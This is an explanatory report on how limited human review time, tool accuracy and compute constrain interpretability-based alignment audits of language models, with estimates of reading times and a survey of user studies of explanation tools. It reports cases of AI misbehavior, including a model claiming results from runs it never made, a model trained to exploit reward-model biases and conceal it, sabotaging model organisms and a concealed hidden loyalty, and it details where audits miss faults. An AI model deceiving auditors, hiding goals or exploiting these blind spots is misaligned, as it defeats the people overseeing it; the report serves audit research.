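# Human review time as a limit on interpretability-based audits of AI models

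## What an interpretability audit asks of human reviewers

An alignment audit is a systematic investigation of whether an AI model has hidden or unwanted behaviors or goals. The models here are large language models, which power chatbots and coding assistants and write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. According to *Spilling the Beans* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced the term "alignment audit" in 2025 out of concern that a model could seem well behaved while pursuing a hidden objective at odds with what its developers want. The term is now used more broadly, and auditors look for flattery and made-up test results as well as sabotage. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has audited several of them before release.

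Some of these audits rely on interpretability, the family of methods that explain a model's behavior from its internal computation. Someone has to read the output of those methods, or at least a summary of it, and a language model yields far more internal evidence than any team could review.

### Access from outside and from inside

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, classify audits by the kind of access the auditor has. Black-box access lets an auditor choose inputs and study the outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and intermediate computations, and train the model further. They call access to training data and documentation "outside-the-box", and a developer can grant or withhold it separately.

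Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a chat in which an early version of the model, with no means of running code, rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that one version won decisively "in my runs". A black-box auditor can see that no runs took place, but would need white-box methods to investigate whether the model's internal state at that moment represented the claim as invented.

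Casper and colleagues argue that questioning a model from outside cannot cover all possible inputs, so auditors have to guess which inputs matter and miss faults that only unusual ones trigger. A developer who knows the tests can also patch the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counters that outputs are direct evidence of what the system does, and that an auditor can easily query it repeatedly. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit, which is compatible with wanting deeper access.

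### What there is to read

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer computes a long list of numbers called an activation. For example, the middle layer computes one such list for the last word of "Golden Gate Bridge". The individual numbers seldom mean much on their own, probably because models represent more concepts than they have numbers and so spread each concept across many of them.

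A feature is a direction in a model's activations, or a particular pattern of values, that tends to correspond to one recognizable concept. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. Almost all of its strongest activity occurs on references to the bridge, and it responds more weakly to similar bridges and nearby attractions.

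They found it with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to break activations down into a small number of active features. One half of the SAE converts the activation into a much longer list in which most entries are zero. The other half tries to rebuild the original from the few entries that remain. For the bridge, one of those entries would be the Golden Gate feature. Training minimizes

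‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ(x) · ‖dᵢ‖

averaged over many activations, where x is the activation, x̂ the rebuilt copy, fᵢ(x) the strength of feature i, and dᵢ the direction that stands for it. The constant λ sets the price of activity. Raise it and the list of active features gets shorter while the copy gets worse. Later designs improved that trade, as *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) recounts, but it has not gone away.

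The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million features, of which roughly 12 million fired at least once in a sample of ten million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 were active on any one token. At that rate, a transcript of 1,000 tokens can have nearly 300,000 feature activations at a single layer.

A list of active features doesn't show how one led to another. An attribution graph is a diagram that shows which features influenced which others as the model produced one output token. *ADAG* (2026) reports that researchers read such graphs by hand for several models asked to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found much the same two steps across the models, first from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin.

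Producing a tidy version of such a graph takes a good deal of work. In the method described in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the raw graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections. Pruning cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and reduces the behavior the graph explains by a fifth, but often still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. To make the graph readable, a person then labels features and gathers related ones into supernodes, which are groups that share one label. When the model completed an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", three separate features responded to "Digital" in its various spellings and contexts. Only the initial D mattered for the acronym, so Ameisen and colleagues grouped the three into one supernode. They tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered every case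 they needed.

A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), pairs one model that turns an activation into text with another that rebuilds the activation from that text. In the browser-game case, the NLA's text for the tokens in question included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session". Reviewers can read this much more quickly than a graph, but it is also easier to over-trust because the training rewards text from which the activation can be rebuilt. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that this training does not require an explanation to rule out a rival one.

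### The audit as a chain of stages

An audit takes several steps to get from the model to a verdict, and each step passes on only some of the evidence. The table lists these steps, with examples from the audit in Anthropic's September 2026 system card unless another source is cited.

| Stage | Example | Where a person's time enters |
|---|---|---|
| Elicit behavior | An investigator model runs about 4,100 sessions with the model under study | Writing most of the roughly 2,100 scenario descriptions |
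| Extract internal evidence | Software records activations from selected transcripts | Building and maintaining the tools |
| Explain it | An NLA turns activations into text | Little with an NLA; labeling and grouping by hand in the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues |
| Rank it | A judge model scores transcripts on several dozen dimensions | Deciding what to score, and how high a score earns a look |
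| Summarize it | Claude clusters the findings into patterns of behavior | Checking clusters against their sources |
| Judge it | People review the clusters and flagged behaviors | Reading, follow-up and the decision itself |

The stages do not always run in the order a table suggests. In that audit, automated monitoring first flagged worrying transcripts, and the auditors used the NLA mostly on those, so one round of ranking came before any extraction. Auditors may also have to return to earlier stages. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the study of a network's internals as decomposition, description and then validation, which tests whether the description is right. For validation, the auditor goes back to the model to run new experiments, and this report counts those hours toward the judging stage.

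Anthropic says the whole assessment took "many person-days of expert time". Experts read hundreds of transcripts themselves, while the evaluations generated tens of thousands. Even if all the transcripts they read came from those evaluations, they read at most a few percent of the total. They saw the rest only through a model's scores and summaries, or not at all.

### A simple model of what survives

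Two measures describe how well an audit does. Recall is the share of real problems that it finds, and precision is the share of flagged items that are real problems. Both terms apply to a single stage as well, and a stage's recall is then the share of incoming evidence of real problems that it passes on. If stage i has recall rᵢ and takes hᵢ human hours, then for an audit of n stages

R = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ  and  H = h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ

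where R is the recall of the whole audit and H its cost in human time. Losses multiply and hours add. Suppose each of the five stages ahead of the human judge keeps 80 percent of the evidence, a respectable figure for any one of them. Together they keep 0.8⁵, or 33 percent. A flawless judge at the end of that chain would still miss two problems in three.

The lower the precision of the flagging method, the more time reviewers spend per true finding. If one flagged item in ten is real and each takes fifteen minutes to read, reviewers spend an average of two and a half hours per true finding, most of it on false alarms.

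The multiplication assumes that stages are independent, so that what one loses doesn't affect what the next loses. Real stages may well not be independent, and the error can go in either direction. If all five stages lose the same fifth of the evidence, 80 percent survives, but if each loses a different fifth, none does. The first pattern seems more likely for conspicuous misbehavior, which is easy to provoke and hard to overlook in a summary. In that case, the formula would underestimate how much evidence survives.

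A misbehaving model also often leaves traces in many transcripts, and an auditor may need only one of them. If each of five traces has an independent 33 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is about 86 percent. But a bad summary can hide all five. People can also work around a failed stage. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit in which the overall summaries failed to flag two sabotaging models, and the human auditor caught both by opening the underlying transcripts. The product is therefore best treated as a first estimate, useful mainly for showing how quickly modest losses compound.

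Recall is hard to measure on a real model because nobody has a full list of its faults. Researchers therefore measure it on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known fault. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 of them, with behaviors such as a hidden loyalty that the model does not admit to when asked. A test in which auditors look for a planted behavior is called an auditing game. It is uncertain how well recall on planted faults predicts recall on faults that arise by accident.

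### When human time is the limit

Based on their work on Claude Opus 4, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic named scalability in July 2025 as one of two major challenges for alignment audits. An audit takes a lot of researcher time. Faster AI development means more models to audit, and each audit has more to cover, so these increases compound. They saw a risk that "unassisted humans will be unable to keep up."

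The other challenge for Bricken and colleagues was validation, or how to know that an audit caught everything, which is also limited by human time. A person who has played an auditing game once knows the answer and cannot play it again. Auditors also differ in skill, and the researchers thought it nearly impossible to recruit enough experts for meaningful statistics. To address both challenges, they built auditing agents, AI systems that use a set of tools to investigate another model on their own, but one of the agents produced many transcripts that a person still had to review.

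All this shows that audits take many expert hours and are likely to take more. It does not show that human attention is what holds audits back, though people often draw that conclusion. Human time is a binding constraint only if having more of it would improve the result, so the test is whether one more reviewer-hour would raise recall, and by how much.

By the formula, if the five earlier stages together keep 33 percent of the evidence and an extra hour raises the judge's own recall from 40 to 50 percent, the audit's recall rises by about 3 percentage points. If each of those stages had kept 90 percent, the same hour would have added nearly 6 points. Better tools can therefore make a reviewer's hour more useful, and an audit with poor tools may gain little from hiring more reviewers. The hour might do more good spent on writing scenarios than on judging if most of the evidence is lost at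 elicitation. Several limits can apply at once, so calling human time the main one requires a comparison with what the same money would buy elsewhere.

Tool accuracy, rather than review time, could be the main limit on an audit. To draw their graphs, Ameisen and colleagues replace parts of the original model with a more readable network. The best version picked the same next token as the original on only about half of a varied set of test prompts. They correct for the mismatch on each prompt they study, but the corrected version may still reach the answer by a different route from the original. When it does, spending more time on the graph gives reviewers a more careful reading of the wrong mechanism. Experiments on the original model can reveal the error, but they take more hours of work.

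Compute, the processing power for running the model and training the tools, also limits audits. A behavior that appears once in 100,000 sessions has about a 4 percent chance of appearing in 4,100, so reviewers would probably have no example of it to find. Anthropic regards some behaviors as too rare to characterize well with any feasible number of sessions. It also lists very long tasks and languages other than English as blind spots, and covering those requires different sessions rather than more reviewers.

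Access to training data also matters. When Bricken and colleagues tested their agents on an auditing game that human teams had played before, interpretability tools and a search engine over the model's training data proved key to winning. An outside auditor may have full white-box access but lack the training data, and adding reviewers would be a poor substitute for it.

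## How long it takes to read a model's internals by hand

Few researchers have published how long it takes a person to interpret part of a model. The published times for single features come from user studies of image models. The times for attribution graphs, which audits of language models would depend on, are experienced researchers' impressions of how fast they work.

### Single features

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people to interpret two SAE features from a vision model, one that responded to tree branches and one that responded to water. For each feature, participants looked at five images that activated it strongly, with each image's 16 patches scored low, medium or high. They wrote down what they thought the feature detected, then predicted the score of every patch in ten more images. Participants took an average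 of 25 minutes for both features, or about 12.5 minutes per feature.

That estimate is probably too high for labeling alone, since an auditor would normally skip the 160 predictions per feature. But the researchers also made the task easier by using a coarse scale and only two features. Even so, they discarded the responses of five participants whose explanations were missing or too vague, such as "an object part". Most of the others recognized branches and water, but their predictions of when the features would be active correlated only moderately with the real scores (0.51 and 0.63 on average).

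*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a lighter task. Sixteen students with no background in the field spent about two hours each judging whether features were interpretable, answering "Yes", "Maybe" or "No". The two hours cover a whole session, so they don't give a time per feature. The researchers also annotated about 6,600 features themselves, with repeated cross-checks. At twelve and a half minutes per feature, the work would have taken 1,375 hours, though they presumably worked faster without the prediction exercise. They found that features in the middle layers, such as one for the narrow space between two objects, often took considerable effort to interpret.

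The time needed also depends on how precise a label has to be. Ameisen and colleagues checked their labels for arithmetic features against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and found many mistakes in the labels they had based on text examples alone. They had interpreted one feature as "the sum ends in 5", for example, when it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect worse labeling errors for features related to refusing a request, which can't be checked exhaustively.

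Reading the roughly 12 million features that fired in Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE would take 2.5 million hours at the vision study's pace. Auditors therefore need a way to find the features that mattered for a particular output.

### Working through an attribution graph

An attribution graph limits the reading to the features that influenced one output token. After software computes the graph, the researcher prunes it, labels the remaining features, groups them and tests the result.

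Pruning relies on a measure of how much each node influences the output, directly or through other nodes. Let A be the table of connection strengths, taken as absolute values and scaled so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. The total influence of one node on another is then an entry in

B = A + A² + A³ + …

where A² covers paths of two steps, A³ paths of three, and so on. The researcher sets a threshold, and the software keeps the most influential nodes. For one acronym prompt, the thresholds that Ameisen and colleagues tried left between 27 and 236 nodes.

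To label a feature, a researcher reads the text snippets on which it was most active and checks which output tokens it promotes. Features that respond to a particular word, or promote one, are the easiest to label, but even these can mislead a researcher who looks at only one prompt. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, describe a feature that peaks on the word "is" in a question about a state capital. When they tried other prompts, it also peaked on words such as "the" and "as", just before the word "capital". They concluded that the feature helps the model produce "capital" and has little to do with "is".

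There is no fixed rule for grouping the labeled features into supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues grouped features that respond to similar text or have similar effects on the output, depending on the claim they wanted to examine. They describe the work as labor-intensive and think it probably loses information.

The last step is to suppress or boost a group of features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using Claude 3.5 Haiku and a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for saying a capital largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". They had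 settled on their labels and groups before measuring these effects, so they could not adjust either to fit the results.

### Where the one-to-two-hour figure comes from

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, cite Lindsey and colleagues when they write that fully annotating a graph can take "one to two researcher-hours". Lindsey and colleagues give a looser estimate, as an impression from their own work. They say that a trained person can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and that the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours, though validation can take longer. Annotating a graph in full may well take more time than seeing the overall picture.

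Birardi and Paulo give a similar figure of about two hours per prompt for an experienced reader. An earlier post on the same project, *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, attributes the figure to a podcast from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts features and attribution graphs. Neither figure traces back to a timed study, and both may reflect the experience of the same small community.

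Beginners are likely to be much slower. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their interface takes time to master. The post's author describes spending several days annotating printed activations for the Dallas prompt by hand, though that was exploratory work and so is a poor guide to how long routine reading takes.

| Task | Reported time | Readers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpret two image features and predict their activity | 25 minutes on average | 21 participants | User study by Chiaburu and colleagues |
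| Rate whether image features are interpretable | About 2 hours per session | 16 students | User study in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* |
| Spot key mechanisms in a graph | Under 10 minutes at best | Trained researchers | Impression of Lindsey and colleagues |
| Understand the overall picture in a graph | 1 to 2 hours | Trained researchers | Impression of Lindsey and colleagues |
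| Analyze one prompt | About 2 hours | Experienced researcher | Podcast remark cited in *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* |

The graph times also apply only when the method works. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If readers spent as long on the failures as on the successes, they would need four to eight hours for each useful reading. If they gave up on each failure after ten minutes, they would need one and a half to two and a half hours.

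Many of the failures would remain even with more time. The graphs do not explain why the model attends to particular earlier words, which is sometimes the interesting part. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that responds to text following "(B)", but it did not show how the model had recognized 1945 as the right year.

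### What the reader leaves out

"The capital of the state containing Dallas is" is one of the few prompts for which a published human annotation can be compared with the full graph. Birardi and Paulo ran it through Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and the resulting graph has 1,182 features. Graphs for short factual prompts on this model typically contain 600 to 5,000. The human annotation on Neuronpedia pins 21 of the 1,182 features, or less than 2 percent, in five named groups. That count is fairly typical, since people had grouped about 34 features on average in 15 human-annotated graphs that Patel and colleagues examined.

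Two scores measure how much of the graph such a selection explains, and both treat every unpinned feature as unexplained. Completeness looks at each node's immediate inputs:

completeness = Σ wₜsₜ / Σ wₜ

where sₜ is the share of node t's input that comes from pinned features or from the words of the prompt, and wₜ is the node's influence on the output. Replacement is stricter. It is the share of influence that runs all the way from the prompt to the output through pinned features, with no unexplained step in between.

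The human annotation has a completeness of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30. Its 21 features account for most of what feeds directly into the nodes of the simplified graph, but 70 percent of the influence between the question and the answer passes at some point through something outside the annotation. The scores can differ this much because the unexplained share grows with each step in a path. If 70 percent of the influence is explained at each of three steps, only 0.7³, or 34 percent, is explained from end to end.

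The annotator could not have recovered all of the missing 70 percentage points. The earlier post reports a replacement score of 0.72 for a graph of the same prompt before anyone had selected features from it. If the two graphs are comparable, about 28 of the 70 points come from errors in the readable network that stands in for the original model, and about 42 come from the human selection. A larger selection can recover some of those 42 points, since an automatic method that grouped 458 features reached 0.53.

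A low score doesn't make the annotation wrong. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score their own hand-drawn diagrams because these leave out "boring" but necessary parts, such as features that activate on math prompts. The 21 features also affect the model's answers. Birardi and Paulo took the same question about each of the other 49 states, suppressed the features for that state and boosted the ones from the human annotation. For 38 of the 49, they could get the model to answer "Austin", which never happened with random sets of features.

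Skipping the boring parts is reasonable when explaining a model's answer about geography, but an auditor has to decide what is boring before knowing what is wrong with the model. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that Samuel Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit known biases in reward models and to keep quiet about it. Reward models score a model's outputs during training. Lindsey's team tried 100 short chat prompts on various subjects, and one feature representing those biases was active on all of them. When the team removed the chat formatting, the feature was active on only one.

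Anyone who opened that feature's top examples would have seen text about the biases. But a reader short of time could easily skip the feature, assuming it concerned formatting because it was active in every conversation. The feature was relevant to one of the model's habits, which was to follow a requested poem with an extra rhyme about the task. When the researchers suppressed this feature and several related ones, the probability of the extra rhyme fell from about 48 to 12 percent.

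### The cost of reading a whole answer

Each graph explains one output token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens would need 1,000 graphs. At one to two hours each, reading them would take one researcher 1,000 to 2,000 hours, or roughly six months to a year of full-time work. Even ten minutes on each would take about four weeks. Anthropic's September 2026 audit had roughly 4,100 investigator sessions. If each contained just one such answer, reading all the graphs would take between 4 and 8 million hours.

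This estimate could be too low or too high. Graphs grow with the amount of text before the token, so those for the end of a long answer would probably take longer to read than those for a short prompt, and the figure excludes most validation. But Lindsey and colleagues often found the same feature active on many neighboring tokens with similar connections, so a reviewer could reuse one label across many graphs. Even if that cut the work by four-fifths, a single answer would still take 200 to 400 hours.

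No auditor would read a graph for every token, and most of the effort would be wasted, because many tokens follow from grammar or from what the model has just written. In one of their evaluations, Ameisen and colleagues excluded tokens that the model predicted with more than 80 percent confidence, since these tend to be uninteresting. A well-chosen graph can also explain more than its own token. When Lindsey and colleagues traced "rabbit", the last word of a rhyming line, they found that features for possible rhymes were active before the line began and influenced how the model wrote the rest of the line.

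Reading selectively is therefore the only practical option. In twenty person-days, reviewers could read 80 to 160 graphs, which is a useful number for investigating a few suspicious passages. The limit is reading time rather than the supply of graphs. Anthropic's *Open source circuit tracing*, which announced public tools for making these graphs, included some that the company's own researchers had not yet analyzed.

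The drawback is that the auditor needs a reason to look at a particular token. Lindsey and colleagues could build their graph for the extra rhyme at the word "And", where the rhyme began. If a model withholds a warning it should have given, there may be no obvious token to start from. The graphs also show only active features by default, so they can miss cases where the model stayed silent because something suppressed a feature. Ameisen and colleagues describe a case of suppression in which features for familiar names suppress the features that lead the model to say it can't answer. An auditor can add a suppressed feature to the graph, but only if they already suspect it was involved.

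Finding no problem in a small number of graphs is also weak evidence that none exists. Suppose a worrying mechanism is active on 1 percent of tokens and an auditor reads 100 graphs chosen at random, which takes 100 to 200 hours. The chance that at least one graph involves the mechanism is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. If only a quarter of the graphs are intelligible, the chance that at least one of those involves it is about 22 percent. Choosing tokens well could improve these odds considerably, but the auditor could then no longer use the sample to estimate how common the mechanism is. Lindsey and colleagues see a "very significant likelihood" that their method would miss important safety-relevant computation, and say that concern about a model should fall only modestly if the method finds no problems.

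## Whether explanation tools help people find faults

Time spent reading a model's internals helps an audit only if it makes faults easier to find. Most user studies of explanation tools measure whether people like the tool, understand the model better, or can predict its behavior, not whether the tool helps them find faults. An auditor might enjoy browsing a model's features, learn what many of them respond to, and correctly predict its answers about state capitals, but never notice that it flatters its users.

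*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, proposes separate tests for some of these outcomes. In one, people predict how a model will behave on new inputs. In another, they see the model's errors and try to identify the cause. Auditors have a harder job than people in the second test because they must find the errors themselves.

### Controlled studies from 2018 to 2023

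Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with a total of 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated apartment prices in New York with help from a simple statistical model. Some could see how the model worked, for example that it added $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, but both versions gave practically the same predictions, so differences in people's answers came from how the model was presented.

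Participants who saw the workings of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, but seeing them made people worse at correcting the model's mistakes. One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the model priced it far too high. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see the workings stayed closer to this inflated price than those who could not (p = 0.003). A second experiment with 750 new participants found the same result.

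The apartment's odd layout was at least in plain view. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied a better-hidden fault, in which an image model relies on a meaningless shortcut in its training data. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Answers ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only some of the participants about possible shortcuts. They compared three kinds of explanation with a version that showed only predictions:

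- maps of the parts of an image that mattered most
- scores for how much certain concepts, chosen in advance, mattered
- lists of the training images that most influenced an answer

Participants who had not been warned gave faulty models a median rating of 3 with each kind of explanation and 4 with no explanation. The explanations made people more hesitant, but not enough to reject the models. People who saw lists of training images also gave sound models a median rating of 3, so their hesitation was largely unrelated to the fault. Among participants who had been warned, only those who saw concept scores rejected the faulty models, giving them a median rating of 2.

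Part of the problem lay in the explanations themselves. In a separate test without human participants, Adebayo and colleagues added a hospital's tag to the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, and the model learned to use the tag as a shortcut. Explanations of X-rays without the tag did not conclusively reveal this, and more time studying them would probably have taught an auditor little more. Maps for X-rays with the tag highlighted it, but often did so even for models that ignored it.

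*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives more hopeful evidence that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. This evidence comes from scoring the explanations rather than testing people, who could still overlook a clue that an explanation contains.

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could identify planted faults. They trained an image classifier to give particular wrong answers in response to 12 triggers. For example, a fork in the picture could make it answer "cicada". They then used nine tools to generate images meant to resemble each trigger, and asked 1,000 people, in groups of 100, to pick the real trigger from eight options. Random guessing would be correct 12.5 percent of the time. No single tool got people above 50 percent correct, and none worked in general for triggers that changed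 the style of the whole image.

Even a score of 50 percent would overstate how many people recognized the trigger from the images. If everyone who failed to recognize it guessed at random among the eight options, only about 43 percent recognized it. Auditors also don't have a list of options to choose from. Casper and colleagues add that planted faults may be much easier to find than real ones, because models tend to learn planted faults so strongly.

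Later work is somewhat more encouraging. Furby (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, reviews research on models that reach their answers through named concepts. In one study Furby describes, pruning concepts with human guidance worked better than pruning at random and only slightly worse than retraining. Furby takes this as evidence that concept explanations help people understand a model's bias, but found no study that tested such models on real-world tasks.

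### Studies of SAE-based and circuit-based tools

The earlier studies mostly used image models and older kinds of explanation. Researchers have since tested tools that show people the internals of language models, though mostly in small studies.

*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that helps users find SAE features matching a concept, and mainly measures whether people liked it. Twelve computer science students spent 20 minutes looking for the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 exploring a subject of their choice, with no other tool for comparison. On a questionnaire, their average ratings ranged from 4.33 to 4.67 out of 5. They also rated whether the tool helped them verify that a feature matched a concept, but those ratings show only that they thought it did.

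*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) used a task closer to an audit. Its tool, SAEfarer, can rank features by how often a model makes mistakes when each feature is active. Five PhD students who already knew about SAEs attended two-hour sessions, which included 30 minutes exploring a model that sorts news articles by topic. This study also did not compare its tool with another.

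The students liked SAEfarer, but some found features with high error rates and couldn't tell whether anything was wrong with the model. The tool showed only a few words around each active token. Short snippets save reading time, but these were too short for the students to tell whether the model had misread an article or the article had the wrong label. The ranking also requires a correct answer for every article, which an auditor looking for hidden behavior usually doesn't have.

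In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested people's understanding of how language models produce text. The PatchLens tool shows which tokens a model favors at each layer and lets users copy an activation from one prompt into another to see how the output changes. The researchers analyzed results from 61 non-experts, of whom 32 used PatchLens and 29 used Transformer Explainer, a tool that teaches how such models are built. On 13 questions, the PatchLens group averaged 7.44 correct answers and the other group 8.66. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.34 more, so the study doesn't show which tool taught more.

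PatchLens users nevertheless rated their own understanding slightly higher than the other group did (3.45 out of 5, against 3.30) and found the work less mentally demanding. Their self-ratings exceeded their scores on six of nine topics, compared with one of nine in the other group. The study was too small to test this pattern topic by topic, but the pattern is a reason not to treat an auditor's confidence as evidence of understanding. PatchLens did encourage people to test their own ideas, which auditors also need to do. Of its 32 users, 21 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one of 29 in the other group.

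In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested how well people could predict what activates a feature from its description. They compared descriptions in ordinary English with descriptions in a compact notation that can specify, for example, a time followed by the exact text "p.m.". They gave 24 AI experts descriptions of 12 features from GPT-2, a small language model. For each feature, participants wrote three phrases that should activate it and one near miss that should not. A large gap in activation between the phrases and the near miss meant that participants had understood what the feature responds to.

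Participants did at least as well with the notation as with English descriptions on 9 of the 12 features. For the "p.m." feature, everyone who read the notation included "p.m." in their phrases, while one reader of the English description thought any evening time would match. But the researchers had picked features with accurate descriptions, so the result doesn't show whether readers would notice a wrong one.

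In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) did ask people to look for faults, but in explanations of a model's features rather than in the model's behavior. Three interpretability researchers checked machine-written explanations for 16,384 features of Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model. They sorted the features into five categories, such as "well-explained" and "noisy activation", meaning the feature has no coherent pattern. In about two hours, each researcher gave 85 to 106 features a final label by hand, and software extended their judgments to the rest.

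The study scored the labels on 233 features, using a reference set that one of the researchers had prepared with help from an AI model. The score for each category was

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is precision and R is recall, and the study averaged it over the five categories. Individual experts scored between 0.37 and 0.41, barely above the 0.36 of a fully automatic method. But they made different mistakes. The automatic method found only 10 percent of the noisy features and passed 58 percent of them as well-explained, while the experts found 67 to 87 percent. An auditor who trusted the automatic labels would often rely on a neat explanation of a feature that has no clear meaning. The experts did worse than the automatic method at recognizing good explanations.

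| Study | Year | Participants | Comparison | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | 2018 | 3,800 lay people | Model's workings visible or hidden | Predicting the model and correcting its mistakes |
| Adebayo and colleagues | 2022 | 200 people, about half with experience of training models | No explanation | Rejecting a faulty model |
| Casper and colleagues | 2023 | 1,000 people | Nine tools, separately and together | Picking a planted trigger from eight options |
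| Li and colleagues | 2025 | 12 students | None | Liking the tool |
| Boggust and colleagues | 2025 | 24 AI experts | Descriptions in ordinary English | Predicting what activates a feature |
| Kerrigan and colleagues | 2026 | 5 PhD students | None | Feedback on the tool |
| Lincroft and colleagues | 2026 | 61 non-experts | Another teaching tool | Understanding language models |
| Kim and colleagues | 2026 | 3 interpretability researchers | Automatic labels | Finding faulty explanations |

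Only Adebayo and colleagues measured whether people could detect a hidden fault in a model without knowing what to look for, and they used an image classifier. The apartment experiments were similar in that participants weren't told about the mistakes in advance, but each mistake was a single wrong price, and anyone could see the apartment's odd layout. None of the five studies of language-model tools measured whether people found an unknown fault in a model's behavior.

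### Overreliance and information overload

Overreliance means accepting a tool's output when it is wrong. The first experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues included a group that estimated apartment prices without a model. On ordinary apartments, people who had the model did better than this group. On a one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment that the model overpriced, they did worse than this group, and those who could see how the model worked did worst.

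The order in which people see the evidence may matter. In a third experiment, 1,000 new participants wrote their own estimates for every apartment before they saw the model. This time, those who saw its workings corrected its mistakes about as well as those who did not. The researchers did not randomly assign people to this procedure or the earlier one, so other differences could explain the change. The result still suggests that auditors should look at the raw evidence before they read an explanation of it.

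One expert in the DECODE study first read a machine-written summary of a feature, "missing", then looked for that idea in the text that activated the feature. The expert found few matches and marked the explanation as needing revision. A closer look later showed that the explanation was right, because the feature responded to phrases such as "citation omitted". The expert reversed two other judgments in the same way. Reading the explanation first can therefore cause false alarms as well as misplaced trust.

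Teaching people how models work may not prevent overreliance. Lincroft and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru. Participants received a short lesson on how a language model works and where it fails. The lesson did not make them accept fewer wrong recommendations, and they ignored correct ones more often.

It is uncertain how strongly overreliance affects people who read explanations of AI systems. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) studies misleading explanations written by language models. It cites older research in which operators accepted wrong automated advice without looking for evidence against it. The paper does not test people, but suggests that even a study of about ten participants would show whether people can spot the corrupted cases.

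Information overload is a different problem, in which people miss what matters because they have too much to look at. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested for it in their fourth experiment, with 800 people. For two apartments that the model badly overpriced, half of the participants saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the model's workings again corrected its prices less than people who did not see them. With the message, the two groups did not differ significantly.

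This fits the idea that the workings had distracted people from the layout. But the message also asked participants to take the layout into account, so it may have helped simply by pointing to the answer. In an audit, a message like that could be sent only if someone already suspected the problem or a tool had flagged it.

Even very little text can overload a reader. In the study by Boggust and colleagues, an English description of a feature that responds to the phrase "expected to" added that the phrase indicates anticipation or prediction. A participant therefore assumed that the feature would not activate on a sentence that merely mentioned the phrase, but it activated strongly. In an early workshop for PatchLens, one of 13 philosophy students generated more graphs than they could read, and said "there were too many of them".

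### Whether more explanation or more time helps

Several studies varied how much explanation people saw, and showing more did not reliably help. In the first two apartment experiments, people who saw the workings of the eight-feature model had the most trouble predicting its output and made the largest pricing errors, though the researchers chose this analysis only after seeing the data.

Short descriptions can also leave out details that people need. For two of the 12 features that Boggust and colleagues tested, people did substantially better with the longer English descriptions. For one of these, the notation specified only that the feature responds to days of the week, so many participants wrote a single word such as "Monday", but the feature responded much more strongly to days mentioned in full sentences.

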